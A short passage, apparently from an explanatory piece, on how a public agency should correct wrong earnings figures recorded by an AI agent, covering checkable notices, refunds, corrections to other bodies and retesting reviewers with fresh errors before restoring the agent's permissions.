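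A notice is more useful if the recipient can check it. "We have recorded your earnings as 400 a week" gives the cleaner a figure to correct, unlike a general announcement about a technical problem. The agency should telephone people who don't reply, refund what they have paid, and send corrections to any other public body that received the wrong figure. Before it restores the agent's permissions, it should repeat the test with new errors, since reviewers may remember the old ones.
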